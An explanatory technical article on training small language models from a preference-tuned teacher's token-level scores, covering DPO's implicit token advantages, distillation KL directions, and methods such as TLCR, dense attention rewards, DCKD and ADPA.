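# Training a small language model on token-level preference signals from a larger one

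## What does it mean to train a small model on a larger model's token-by-token judgments?

A large language model, the *teacher*, can supervise the training of a much smaller one, the *student*. Developers want small models because they cost less to run and fit on local machines, where private data can stay. The teacher often compares complete answers and picks the better one, but it can also give a number for each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. Training can then make some tokens more likely and others less likely within the same sentence. If developers have already tuned the teacher to human preferences, the student might learn those preferences in more detail from these numbers than from a verdict on the whole answer.

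### Probabilities, one token at a time

A *token* is the word or part of a word that a language model produces at one step. At each step, the model takes in the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus all the tokens produced so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After the prefix "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats.

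Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the answer and *y<sub>t</sub>* for the token at position *t*. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given its prefix. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, one with probability 0.9 has about −0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and a teacher can compute all of them in a single pass, even for text it did not write.

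A log-probability measures how expected a token is, not how good it is. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros", which mean the same thing. A model may still give the first a higher probability simply because it is more common in the training data.

### Preferences between whole answers

Language models usually learn what people like from *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step pipeline (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score each with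 the reward model, and adjust the language model to raise the scores.

The usual way to turn pairwise preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The last step also penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on.

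Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the fact that a tuned model already contains an implicit reward, found by comparing the probability it gives an answer with the probability the untuned model gave. DPO therefore trains directly on the pairs, raising the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It makes larger adjustments where the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Small models seem to benefit less. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, saw almost no gain from DPO on two models of under two billion parameters.

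Preference tuning labels the whole answer, with or without a reward model. Lambert contrasts this with instruction tuning, where the model learns to predict each next token of an example. Preference tuning shows a model which of two responses is better and what kind of response to avoid, but it gives a single label to an answer with nine good sentences and one bad one.

### Letting a large model do the ranking

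Human labels are expensive, so Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced some of them with a model's judgments in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They showed a model two answers to a harmful prompt and asked which was better under a written principle. They trained a preference model on those choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, and used the preference model as the reward. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

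Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether such labels could replace human ones. Their labeller, Google's PaLM 2 Large, read two candidate answers, and the team took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as its preference, say 0.6 against 0.4. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order affected the labeller's preference. They trained a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback version to a baseline without preference tuning 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback version, a difference that was not statistically significant. On harmlessness, 88% of the AI-feedback version's responses were harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback version. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

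Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, needed no human annotation. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written answers scored by GPT-4. They paired the top-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a random one of the other three, as the rejected one, and trained on these pairs with DPO. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while Llama2-Chat, a model ten times its size and tuned on human feedback, scored 6.86. This is impressive, but GPT-4 both supplied the scores used in training and grades the answers on MT-Bench.

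Gu and colleagues object that this kind of labelling records which of two answers is better but not by how much. The training data has the same label, "A beats B", whether A is slightly more informative than B or A is harmless and B is dangerous.

### Distillation and its two distances

Lee and colleagues remark that training a reward model on AI labels is a form of *distillation*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used that word for transferring what a large network has learned to a small one. An ordinary training label identifies only the right class. A trained network also gives some probability to the wrong classes, and those probabilities are informative. For example, it is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Hinton and colleagues trained the small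 network to match the whole list of probabilities, which they called soft targets. They first flattened the list with a "temperature" setting so that the tiny probabilities would affect the training.

On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training. It made 74 when trained with soft targets, which are the probabilities that a larger network assigns to each possible answer. The larger network made 67 errors. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they raised its bias toward answering "3" by an amount tuned on that same test set. It had learned about 3s from the larger network's probabilities on other digits, so soft targets can evidently convey information that is missing from the training examples.

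In a language model the classes are tokens and the prefix takes the place of the picture. Let *q* be the teacher's next-token distribution at a prefix *c*, and *π* the student's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them, and it has two directions:

$$\text{forward KL:}\quad D(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{q(a \mid c)}{\pi(a \mid c)}$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad D(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}$$

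Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and rewards the student for covering every token to which the teacher gives substantial probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices instead, which rewards avoiding tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that the loss used with soft targets is forward KL plus a constant.

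The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 49.95% each and a third, nonsensical token 0.1%. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three, while another puts 98% on the first token and 1% on each of the others. The even student has the lower forward KL (0.40 against 1.61), even though it produces the nonsensical token a third of the time. On reverse KL the concentrated student does better (0.64 against 1.67), despite giving only 1% to a token the teacher considers as likely as the first.

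Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied distillation to machine translation in two ways. In the word-level version, the student matched the teacher's distribution at each word of the existing reference translations. In the sequence-level version, the teacher produced new translations of the training sentences and the student trained on those. (Here "sequence-level" refers to whole texts written by the teacher, whereas in work on preferences it refers to a single score for a whole answer.) They measured quality in BLEU points, which reflect overlap with human translations. On English to German, when the student always chose its most probable next word, the word-level version added 0.7 points and the sequence-level version added 4.2. With a more careful search for the best output, the gains shrank to 0.1 and 1.4. On Thai to English, the two versions performed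 about equally well. Kim and Rush suspected that a small network does better to model the teacher's most likely output than to waste capacity on the entire space of translations.

### Who writes the text

In both of those versions, the student trained on text it hadn't written. This is *off-policy* training ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). In *on-policy* training, the student writes the text and something else grades it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning on final outcomes is more like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

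Errors compound in off-policy training because an early mistake takes the student to a prefix unlike anything in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. Song and Zheng cite a classic result on imitation learning, in which a small error rate on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, lead to total error that grows with the square of the sequence length. On-policy distillation of language models goes back at least to ImitKD in 2020, according to the history in *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026). The Qwen team has since used it in building its Qwen3 models.

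Who writes the text is separate from how detailed the feedback is, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) also stresses. RLHF is on-policy, but each answer gets only one score. Kim and Rush's word-level version was off-policy and provided a full probability distribution at every word.

### Four grains of supervision

| Grain | What gets a label | What the teacher must supply |
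|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A complete answer, or a pair of them | A verdict: a choice or a score |
| Reasoning step | Each step of a worked solution | A verdict on every step |
| Written token | Each token in the answer | The log-probability of that token, given its prefix |
| Full next-token distribution | Every token that could have come next | Access to its probabilities over the vocabulary |

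Step-level labels come mainly from work on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a large reward model supplied labels for training other reward models, which were then used to pick the best of 500 solutions. Those trained on step labels beat those trained on whole-solution labels at every amount of data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that collecting step labels from people takes substantial effort. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained to provide them can be biased or open to exploitation, whereas checking the final answer is reliable but doesn't assess the steps that led to it.

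The usual score for a written token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives the token more probability than the student did, the score is positive and training reinforces the token. If the student drew the token from its own distribution, the negative of this score is an unbiased one-sample estimate of the reverse KL at that prefix, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. The estimate takes little compute but covers only one token. Song and Zheng note that a negative score makes a token less likely without identifying a useful replacement, while the full distribution lists all the candidates. A common compromise is to use only the top few candidates.

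Access to the teacher often determines how fine-grained its supervision can be. Matching distributions requires a teacher that exposes its probabilities and, unless extra methods are used, splits text into the same tokens as the student. A teacher behind a commercial service may return only text, in which case its supervision has to take the form of verdicts, critiques or corrections.

The case for finer-grained signals depends on two questions. The first is whether scoring every token trains a small model better than scoring the whole answer. Token-level scores carry more information, but the 2016 translation results suggest that a small student may not be able to use it, although that comparison was off-policy and didn't involve preferences. The second is whether the student acquires the teacher's preferences or only a way of writing that scores well. Zephyr's score of 7.34 is consistent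 with either.

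## How can a preference between whole answers become a score for each token?

Preference tuning gives a teacher nothing but verdicts on complete answers, yet developers can extract a score for every token from the result. They need two copies of the teacher: the *aligned teacher*, after preference tuning, and the *reference teacher*, the same model before it. The score of a token *a* after the prefix *c* is positive if tuning made the token more probable and negative if tuning made it less probable:

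$$A(c,a) = \beta \log \frac{q_{\text{al}}(a \mid c)}{q_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)}$$

Here *q*<sub>al</sub> and *q*<sub>ref</sub> are the two teachers' next-token distributions. The positive number β, chosen before training, controls how strongly DPO keeps the tuned model close to the untuned one. Computing the score takes one pass through each teacher. It is less obvious why a change in probability should measure how good a token is.

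### Writing as a sequence of choices

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues make this argument in *From r to Q* (2024), a follow-up to the original work on DPO. The 2023 derivation treated a whole answer as a single choice, so there were no separate token choices to score. *From r to Q* instead treats writing an answer as a series of choices. At each step, the model chooses a token *a* given the prefix *c*, then adds the token to the prefix. The answer ends when the model produces its end-of-answer token. Each choice may earn a reward *r(c,a)*, and the reward for the answer is the sum of these rewards.

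Preference tuning looks for the model that earns the most reward after paying a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from the reference teacher. Let *V(c)* be the value of a prefix, meaning the reward still to come from there under the best possible play, net of that penalty. A finished answer has a value of zero. If *c′* is the prefix after adding token *a*, reinforcement learning has a known solution to this problem:

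$$q_{\text{al}}(a \mid c) = q_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,a) + V(c') - V(c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model starts from the reference teacher's probabilities and raises those of tokens that lead somewhere good. Dividing by *q*<sub>ref</sub>, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

$$\beta \log \frac{q_{\text{al}}(a \mid c)}{q_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)} = r(c,a) + V(c') - V(c)$$

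The left side is the token's score. The right side is the token's immediate reward, plus the value of the position it leads to, minus the value of the position before it. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the token is than the model's average choice at that point. A token with no immediate reward can still have a positive advantage if it makes a good ending more likely.

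### Back to the whole answer

Add up the scores of all the tokens in an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only the value of the prompt remains:

$$\sum_t A(x, y_{<t}, y_t) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

*R(x,y)* is the total reward for the answer. The token scores therefore add up to the whole answer's reward minus a constant for the prompt. When someone compares two answers to the same prompt, the constant is the same for both and drops out. The difference between the two sums is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. If *y<sup>w</sup>* is the winning answer and *y<sup>l</sup>* the losing one, training the model to predict the recorded choices gives this loss for the pair:

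$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q_{\text{al}}(y^w \mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{q_{\text{al}}(y^l \mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and each log-ratio in it is a sum of token scores. The training is unchanged, so any DPO-tuned teacher already contains these scores. Gao and colleagues train small models on this advantage.

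### A position with three tokens

Suppose the prefix is "The evidence for this claim is", only three tokens can follow it, and β is 0.1. People have tended to prefer answers that admit doubt.

| Token | Reference teacher | Aligned teacher | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.069 |
| "mixed" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.00 | +0.069 |
| "thin" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.029 |

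The aligned teacher still gives "clear" a higher probability than "thin", but "clear" has the worse score because tuning cut its probability by half and that of "thin" by only a quarter. The score measures how much tuning changed a token's probability, not how high that probability is. This partly solves the problem of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros", because the two phrases get the same score if tuning changes their probabilities by the same factor, even if one is much more common.

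The numbers are small because β is small. If two answers' totals differ by about 0.139, the gap between "mixed" and "clear", the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the answer with the higher total about 53% of the time. A larger β would scale up all three scores without changing their order.

The scores also average −0.020 rather than zero when weighted by the reference teacher's probabilities, and +0.020 when weighted by the aligned teacher's, because *V(c)* is a soft average that leans toward the better tokens. In general, the average under the reference teacher equals −β times the KL divergence from the reference teacher to the aligned one, so it is negative whenever the two differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the probability of preferred answers tends to fall during DPO when a model has first been trained on those answers, as is often done. A slightly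 negative score is therefore weak evidence that people disliked a token. Comparing the scores of tokens at the same prefix is safer than relying on the sign alone.

### Which rewards give the same scores

Suppose a reader gives a summary one point for stating the right salary. One reward function awards the point when the correct figure appears, and another awards it when the answer ends. Let β = 1, and let the reference teacher be equally likely to write the right figure or a wrong one. Just before the figure, the value of the prefix is 0.62 under both reward functions. The advantage is then +0.38 for the right figure, −0.62 for a wrong one, and zero for every other token, so the credit goes to the token that settles the outcome, regardless of when the point is awarded.

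More generally, two reward functions give the same advantages if they differ only by a term of the form

$$r'(c,a) = r(c,a) + \Phi(c') - \Phi(c)$$

where Φ is any function of the prefix that is zero for finished answers. This is *potential-based reward shaping*. The added terms cancel along the answer just as the values did, so they alter neither the best policy nor the preferences between answers. Not every extra signal is this harmless. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the teacher's log-probability for a token to the reward can change which policy is best, because that term depends on the chosen token and doesn't cancel.

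Comparing finished answers cannot distinguish these reward functions, however many comparisons are made. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well even when the data is unlimited. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws on their results to show that, if people see everything relevant, unlimited comparisons determine the difference in total reward between any two sequences, and therefore the best policy. This makes the advantage easier to determine than the reward. If the aligned teacher had the right probability for every possible answer, its next-token probabilities would also be right, and so would every token score.

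### What the pairs leave open

No dataset comes close to covering every possible answer. A preference pair provides little information beyond which of two sums, each of perhaps several hundred token scores, should be higher. If the losing answer has two errors and its total should be one point lower, the loss is the same whether the whole point is deducted at one error, split evenly between the two, or deducted at a comma.

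DPO training doesn't identify which tokens made an answer better or worse either. For a given pair, it pushes up the log-probability of every token in the winning answer and pushes down that of every token in the losing answer, all with the same multiplier. If the two answers open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, differences between tokens can arise only because the network uses the same parameters for thousands of pairs. A neutral phrase appears in winners and losers alike, so its pushes roughly cancel, while a common error appears mostly in losers and is pushed down overall. The credit each token gets therefore depends on how the teacher generalises from other answers, and it could easily be wrong for a rare kind of error.

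Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is the optimal policy for *some* reward. The formula will therefore produce token scores from almost any two models, and you can't tell from the formula whether the reward behind those scores has anything to do with what people prefer.

The derivation also needs several assumptions:

- The aligned teacher must be the exact optimum for its reward, relative to that particular reference teacher and that value of β. Real training stops somewhere short of this.
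- Both answers must start from the same prompt and run to the end. Otherwise the prompt's value, or that of an unfinished answer, stays in the comparison.
- A chosen token must simply join the prefix, with no chance event in between. That holds for ordinary text but is less obvious for a model that waits for replies from users or tools.
- People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to summed rewards.

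People might instead judge by regret, which is how far each choice fell short of the best one available. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that a learner then ends up with the advantage. For complete answers to one prompt, both theories predict the same choices, because the advantages sum to the reward minus a constant.

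Comparisons of unfinished answers would give more information about each token's reward, but standard preference datasets contain only finished answers. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward so far plus the value they expect to follow. Under that assumption, comparisons of fragments determine the reward function up to scale and a constant shift.

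### Do the scores land on the right tokens?

Rafailov and colleagues checked this by planting errors. They used DPO to tune Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer, changed the salary to 250k and "entry level" to "management", and scored each token. The two changes stood out, while the other tokens' scores hardly changed. In other examples, the scores picked out a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that didn't belong. These results are encouraging, but they come from a handful of examples with blatant factual errors, and the researchers call for a larger study. The examples also don't test problems such as an overconfident tone or a slightly unhelpful structure, which can't be traced to a single token.

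They also tested the scores indirectly, through beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest total log-probability. According to the theory, this should amount to searching for high reward. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against the human-preferred ones rose by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The totals evidently carry information about quality, but a wider search favors answers that they overrate. The experiment gives less evidence about whether credit is divided correctly among the tokens within an answer.

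Other work gives reasons to doubt DPO's token scores. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that they miss subtle differences between a winning and a losing answer. However, its token-level evidence is a figure showing a single pair, and the paper promotes a rival method. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured how DPO changed the log-probability of each token in the vocabulary of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, averaged over many contexts. As the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakened, the large changes concentrated on a small set of tokens. This could reflect good credit assignment, since few tokens matter much, but it could also reflect a bonus for certain stock words regardless of context.

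*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the scores during training. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final ranking, but the 20% of tokens with the largest scores at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. A developer who stopped training earlier would therefore get noticeably different labels from the same preference data. This seems a more serious problem for someone using the scores to teach another model than for someone who only wants the tuned teacher.

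Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *AlignDistil* that even DPO's total reward for an answer is generally less accurate than a separate reward model's. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out to explain this gap. The decomposition remains popular despite this weakness, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) builds its token-level risk scores on it.

### Turning edits into labels

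Another way to assign credit to individual tokens is to ask a strong model to repair a bad answer and see what it changes. *TLCR* (Yoon et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and told it to improve the rejected one with as few edits as possible. It then found the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the revision. It labeled the tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced as negative, those that GPT-4 added or used as replacements as positive, and the rest as neutral.

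A 7-billion-parameter model, the discriminator, learned from these labels to estimate the probability *D* that a token is positive given the text before it. Its targets were 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. During reinforcement learning, each token received a reward of 2*D* − 1, which ranges from −1 to +1 and is near zero when the prediction is uncertain.

On MT-Bench, the resulting model scored 5.04 out of 10, against 4.68 for reinforcement learning with one reward per answer and 4.89 for a version that gave each token a flat +1, 0 or −1. GPT-4's revisions might have helped just by being better training data, so Yoon and colleagues also ran whole-answer reinforcement learning on pairs of rejected and revised answers. That scored 4.21, which suggests that the token labels helped. Positive and negative rewards also offset each other's effect on answer length.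 With only positive rewards, the model wrote longer answers because they earned more reward, and with only negative rewards, it wrote shorter ones.

The quality of the labels is harder to judge. The discriminator agreed with held-out labels 81.4% of the time, but GPT-4 made those labels too, by the same procedure. Yoon and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that the discriminator reflects human preferences, and explain that labels this fine-grained are hard to get from people. Human annotators compared finished answers from four versions of the model and chose the one trained with this method as the best about 45% of the time, but this tests the training rather than any particular label. A minimal edit also shows only one way to fix an answer. If a sentence has a wrong name and a wrong date that contradict each other, the label depends on which one GPT-4 happened to change.

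### Spreading out a reward model's score

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took token scores from a conventional reward model. Inside such a network, *attention weights* determine how much each token contributes to the representation from which the network computes its output. The researchers took these weights from the last layer, averaged them, and rescaled them to sum to 1 over the answer. Each token then received its share of the final reward:

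$$r_t = \alpha_t \, R(x,y)$$

If an answer has a reward of 2 and its three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the tokens would get rewards of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These still add up to 2, so the best answer remains the best. The weights take almost no extra computation because the reward model already computes them.

The drawback is that attention weights are never negative, so every token in an answer with a positive reward gets a positive share of that reward, including tokens in a false claim that the reward model attended to closely. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which also uses attention to guide rewards, warns that importance is not the same as value.

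Chan and colleagues compared their method with a single reward at the end and with an even split over all tokens. The figures are average rewards during training:

| Task | Single reward at the end | Even split | Attention-based split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, the even split achieved most of the gain, though it contains no information about which tokens matter. Reinforcement learning seems to go more smoothly when rewards are frequent. Better results from token-level rewards therefore don't prove that the credit went to the right tokens, with this method or others. The film reviews are better evidence for attention, since the even split did worse there than a single reward at the end. *RED* (2024), a later redistribution method that uses attention-based credit as a baseline,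 reports consistent gains over a single reward, but one of its main measures is again the reward score.

### Spans, steps and trained token-level reward models

People find it easier to judge a phrase or a line of reasoning than a single token. Yoon and colleagues describe earlier work that gave separate rewards to phrases, and another method that asks a large model to mark the good and bad segments of an answer. Step labels in mathematics also judge spans of text. A trainer still has to turn span labels into token scores, for instance by giving every token in the span the same value or by placing the whole reward on its last token. These choices are fairly arbitrary, but a span label at least identifies which part of the answer was good or bad, which a whole-answer verdict cannot do.

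Another option is to train a reward model to score each token from the start. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with a separate model whose token-level log-likelihoods add up to a reward for the whole answer. Training adjusts these totals to fit recorded preferences. The token scores then guide another model as it writes, without the need to finish every candidate answer before scoring it. However, the training signal again applies only to the totals, so how the reward is divided among tokens depends on how the model generalises, as in DPO.

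The token scores also depend on how they are combined into a score for the whole answer. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to the average token reward, whereas the DPO derivation uses the sum. If every token earns 0.01, a 200-token answer scores higher than a 100-token answer under the sum, but the two tie under the average. Both rules can fit the same recorded preferences while implying different token scores. Yoon and colleagues had already complained that the choice of rule is largely guesswork.

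Labeling tokens directly is more practical when the question is narrower. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a model, trained on token-level labels, that reads a source document and an answer and estimates the probability that each token is factually consistent with the document. Anyone can check such a label by reading the document, but there is no comparable way to verify that a particular comma made an answer less helpful. Factual consistency is only one of the things people want from an answer, so these scores can't represent preferences in general.

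Accuracy on held-out data is not enough to judge any of these models. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* found that reward models with high test accuracy did not necessarily produce better policies. It also reports that its token-level rewards improved reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was correct.

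## How is a small model trained on a preference-tuned teacher's scores?

The simplest way to align a small model with human preferences is to run DPO on it directly, without a teacher. Gao and colleagues tried this with DPO-MIX-7K, a set of about 7,000 preference pairs, and measured the change on MT-Bench. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gained 0.34 points, a Danube model with 1.8 billion gained 0.07, and a Danube model with 500 million lost 0.02. Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results to the limited capacity of small models, which is their main reason for using a large teacher.

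There is little evidence that size is the cause. In the same experiments, LLaMA-2-7B gained only 0.03 from DPO, less than the 0.11 that LLaMA-3.2-1B gained. Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, which gained 0.26 and 0.38, about as much as Mistral. They used about 63,000 prompts with preference pairs and a different judge, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, small models can benefit from DPO, and the amount of preference data may matter as much as model size.

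### Copying the teacher on good and bad answers

Gao and colleagues' first method, Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD), is ordinary distillation applied to preference pairs:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and responses.
2. Tune the teacher with DPO, which produces the aligned teacher.
3. Run the aligned teacher over both answers in every preference pair and store its 50 highest next-token probabilities at each position.
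4. Train the student to match those probabilities, and also to predict the tokens of the preferred answer.

The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\left[\sum_{c \in y^w} D(q_{\text{al}} \,\|\, \pi) + \sum_{c \in y^l} D(q_{\text{al}} \,\|\, \pi)\right]$$

The sums run over the prefixes in the preferred answer *y<sup>w</sup>* and the dispreferred answer *y<sup>l</sup>*, and *D* is the forward KL at each prefix. The supervised fine-tuning loss, L<sub>SFT</sub>, is the average negative log-probability of the preferred answer's tokens. The weight α sets how much the copying counts.

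The student can train on dispreferred answers because at each point it learns what the aligned teacher would probably write next, not the token that actually follows in the answer. Just before a false claim, the teacher may put most of its probability on something else, and just after it, on words that retract the claim.

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method and compared each reduced version with the full one on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 picked the better of two answers. A 50% win rate means a tie. Students trained without the dispreferred answers won between 38% and 40% of the time. Some of this loss may be because the change also removes about half of the text on which the student copies the teacher. They also replaced the aligned teacher with one that had only supervised training on preferred answers. The win rate was 35.6% for the 1.8-billion-parameter student but 48.2% for the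 500-million-parameter one, so the teacher's DPO training hardly mattered for the smallest student on AlpacaEval.

### Following what preference tuning changed

Copying the teacher transfers its grammar, facts and stock phrases along with its preferences. A small student may use much of its capacity on the parts unrelated to preferences. Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), Gao and colleagues' second method, uses the token scores derived in the previous section, which measure how DPO changed the teacher.

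In the earlier three-token example, a student that copies the aligned teacher will write "clear" more often than "thin", even though "clear" has the lower score. A token scores zero if DPO did not change its probability, however common the token is.

ADPA starts with the same two steps as DCKD, and the trainer keeps the teacher from before DPO as the reference teacher. Then:

1. The student writes an answer to every prompt in the preference data.
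2. Both teachers process these answers, and the trainer stores the difference between their log-probabilities for the likely tokens at each position.
3. The student trains on this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \gamma \sum_{t} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{q_{\text{al}}(a \mid c_t)}{q_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c_t)}$$

*c<sub>t</sub>* is the prompt plus the student's answer up to position *t*. The inner sum is the expected score of the student's next token. It omits the factor β, which the weight γ absorbs. Because the sum covers many candidates, the student gets feedback on tokens it could have written as well as those it wrote.

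The student generates its answers only once, before this stage of training, so they match its own distribution at the start but become less representative as it changes. Because the answers are fixed, the trainer can compute all the scores in advance, after which a training run takes about as much compute as ordinary distillation.

ADPA+ puts the two methods together. The student first trains with DCKD, then writes a fresh set of answers and continues with ADPA.

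A derivative shows how the scores act on the student. A *logit* is the raw number that a model gives a token before converting the numbers into probabilities. Write ℓ(*a*) for the log-ratio in the loss, and ℓ̄ for its average under the student's probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\sum_b \pi(b)\,\ell(b) = \pi(a)\left(\ell(a) - \bar{\ell}\right)$$

where *z<sub>a</sub>* is the student's logit for *a*. Gao and colleagues describe the update as raising tokens with a positive advantage and lowering those with a negative one. More exactly, it raises the logits of tokens that score above the student's average at that prefix. This is fortunate, since a slightly negative score is weak evidence against a token. The factor π(*a*) is less helpful: if the student gives an excellent word a probability of one in a thousand, the push on that word is tiny.

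### What keeps the student from always choosing one token

The preference term is linear in the student's probabilities, so maximizing it alone pushes the student to always write the token with the highest log-ratio. In the example, the log-ratios are −0.69 for "clear", +0.69 for "mixed" and −0.29 for "thin". A student that matches the aligned teacher's probabilities gets an expected log-ratio of 0.20. A student that always writes "mixed" gets 0.69, the highest possible value, even though the aligned teacher writes it only 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF prevents this by penalizing distance from the starting model, but ADPA has no such penalty.

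Rare tokens make the problem worse. Suppose DPO raises a fourth token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. Its log-ratio is 2.30, the highest of all, so a student would maximize the preference term alone by always choosing that token, even though the aligned teacher chooses it only once in a thousand times.

The supervised term counters this because its loss grows without limit as the probability of a recorded token approaches zero. To see how the two terms balance, suppose they apply at the same prefix, and let *d(a)* be how often each token follows it in the recorded answers. The combined loss is lowest at

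$$\pi(a) = \frac{d(a)}{\lambda - \gamma\,\ell(a)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the recorded answers follow the reference teacher's frequencies (50%, 30% and 20%), the student writes "mixed" 60% of the time at γ = 1, 83% at γ = 3 and 89% at γ = 5. The supervised term turns an all-or-nothing choice into a gradual one.

In real training, the supervised term constrains the student less than this, because it applies to prefixes from the recorded preferred answers, while the preference term applies to prefixes from the student's own answers. These answers may have little in common beyond the prompt. The supervised term affects the student's behavior on its own text only because the same parameters determine its predictions on both.

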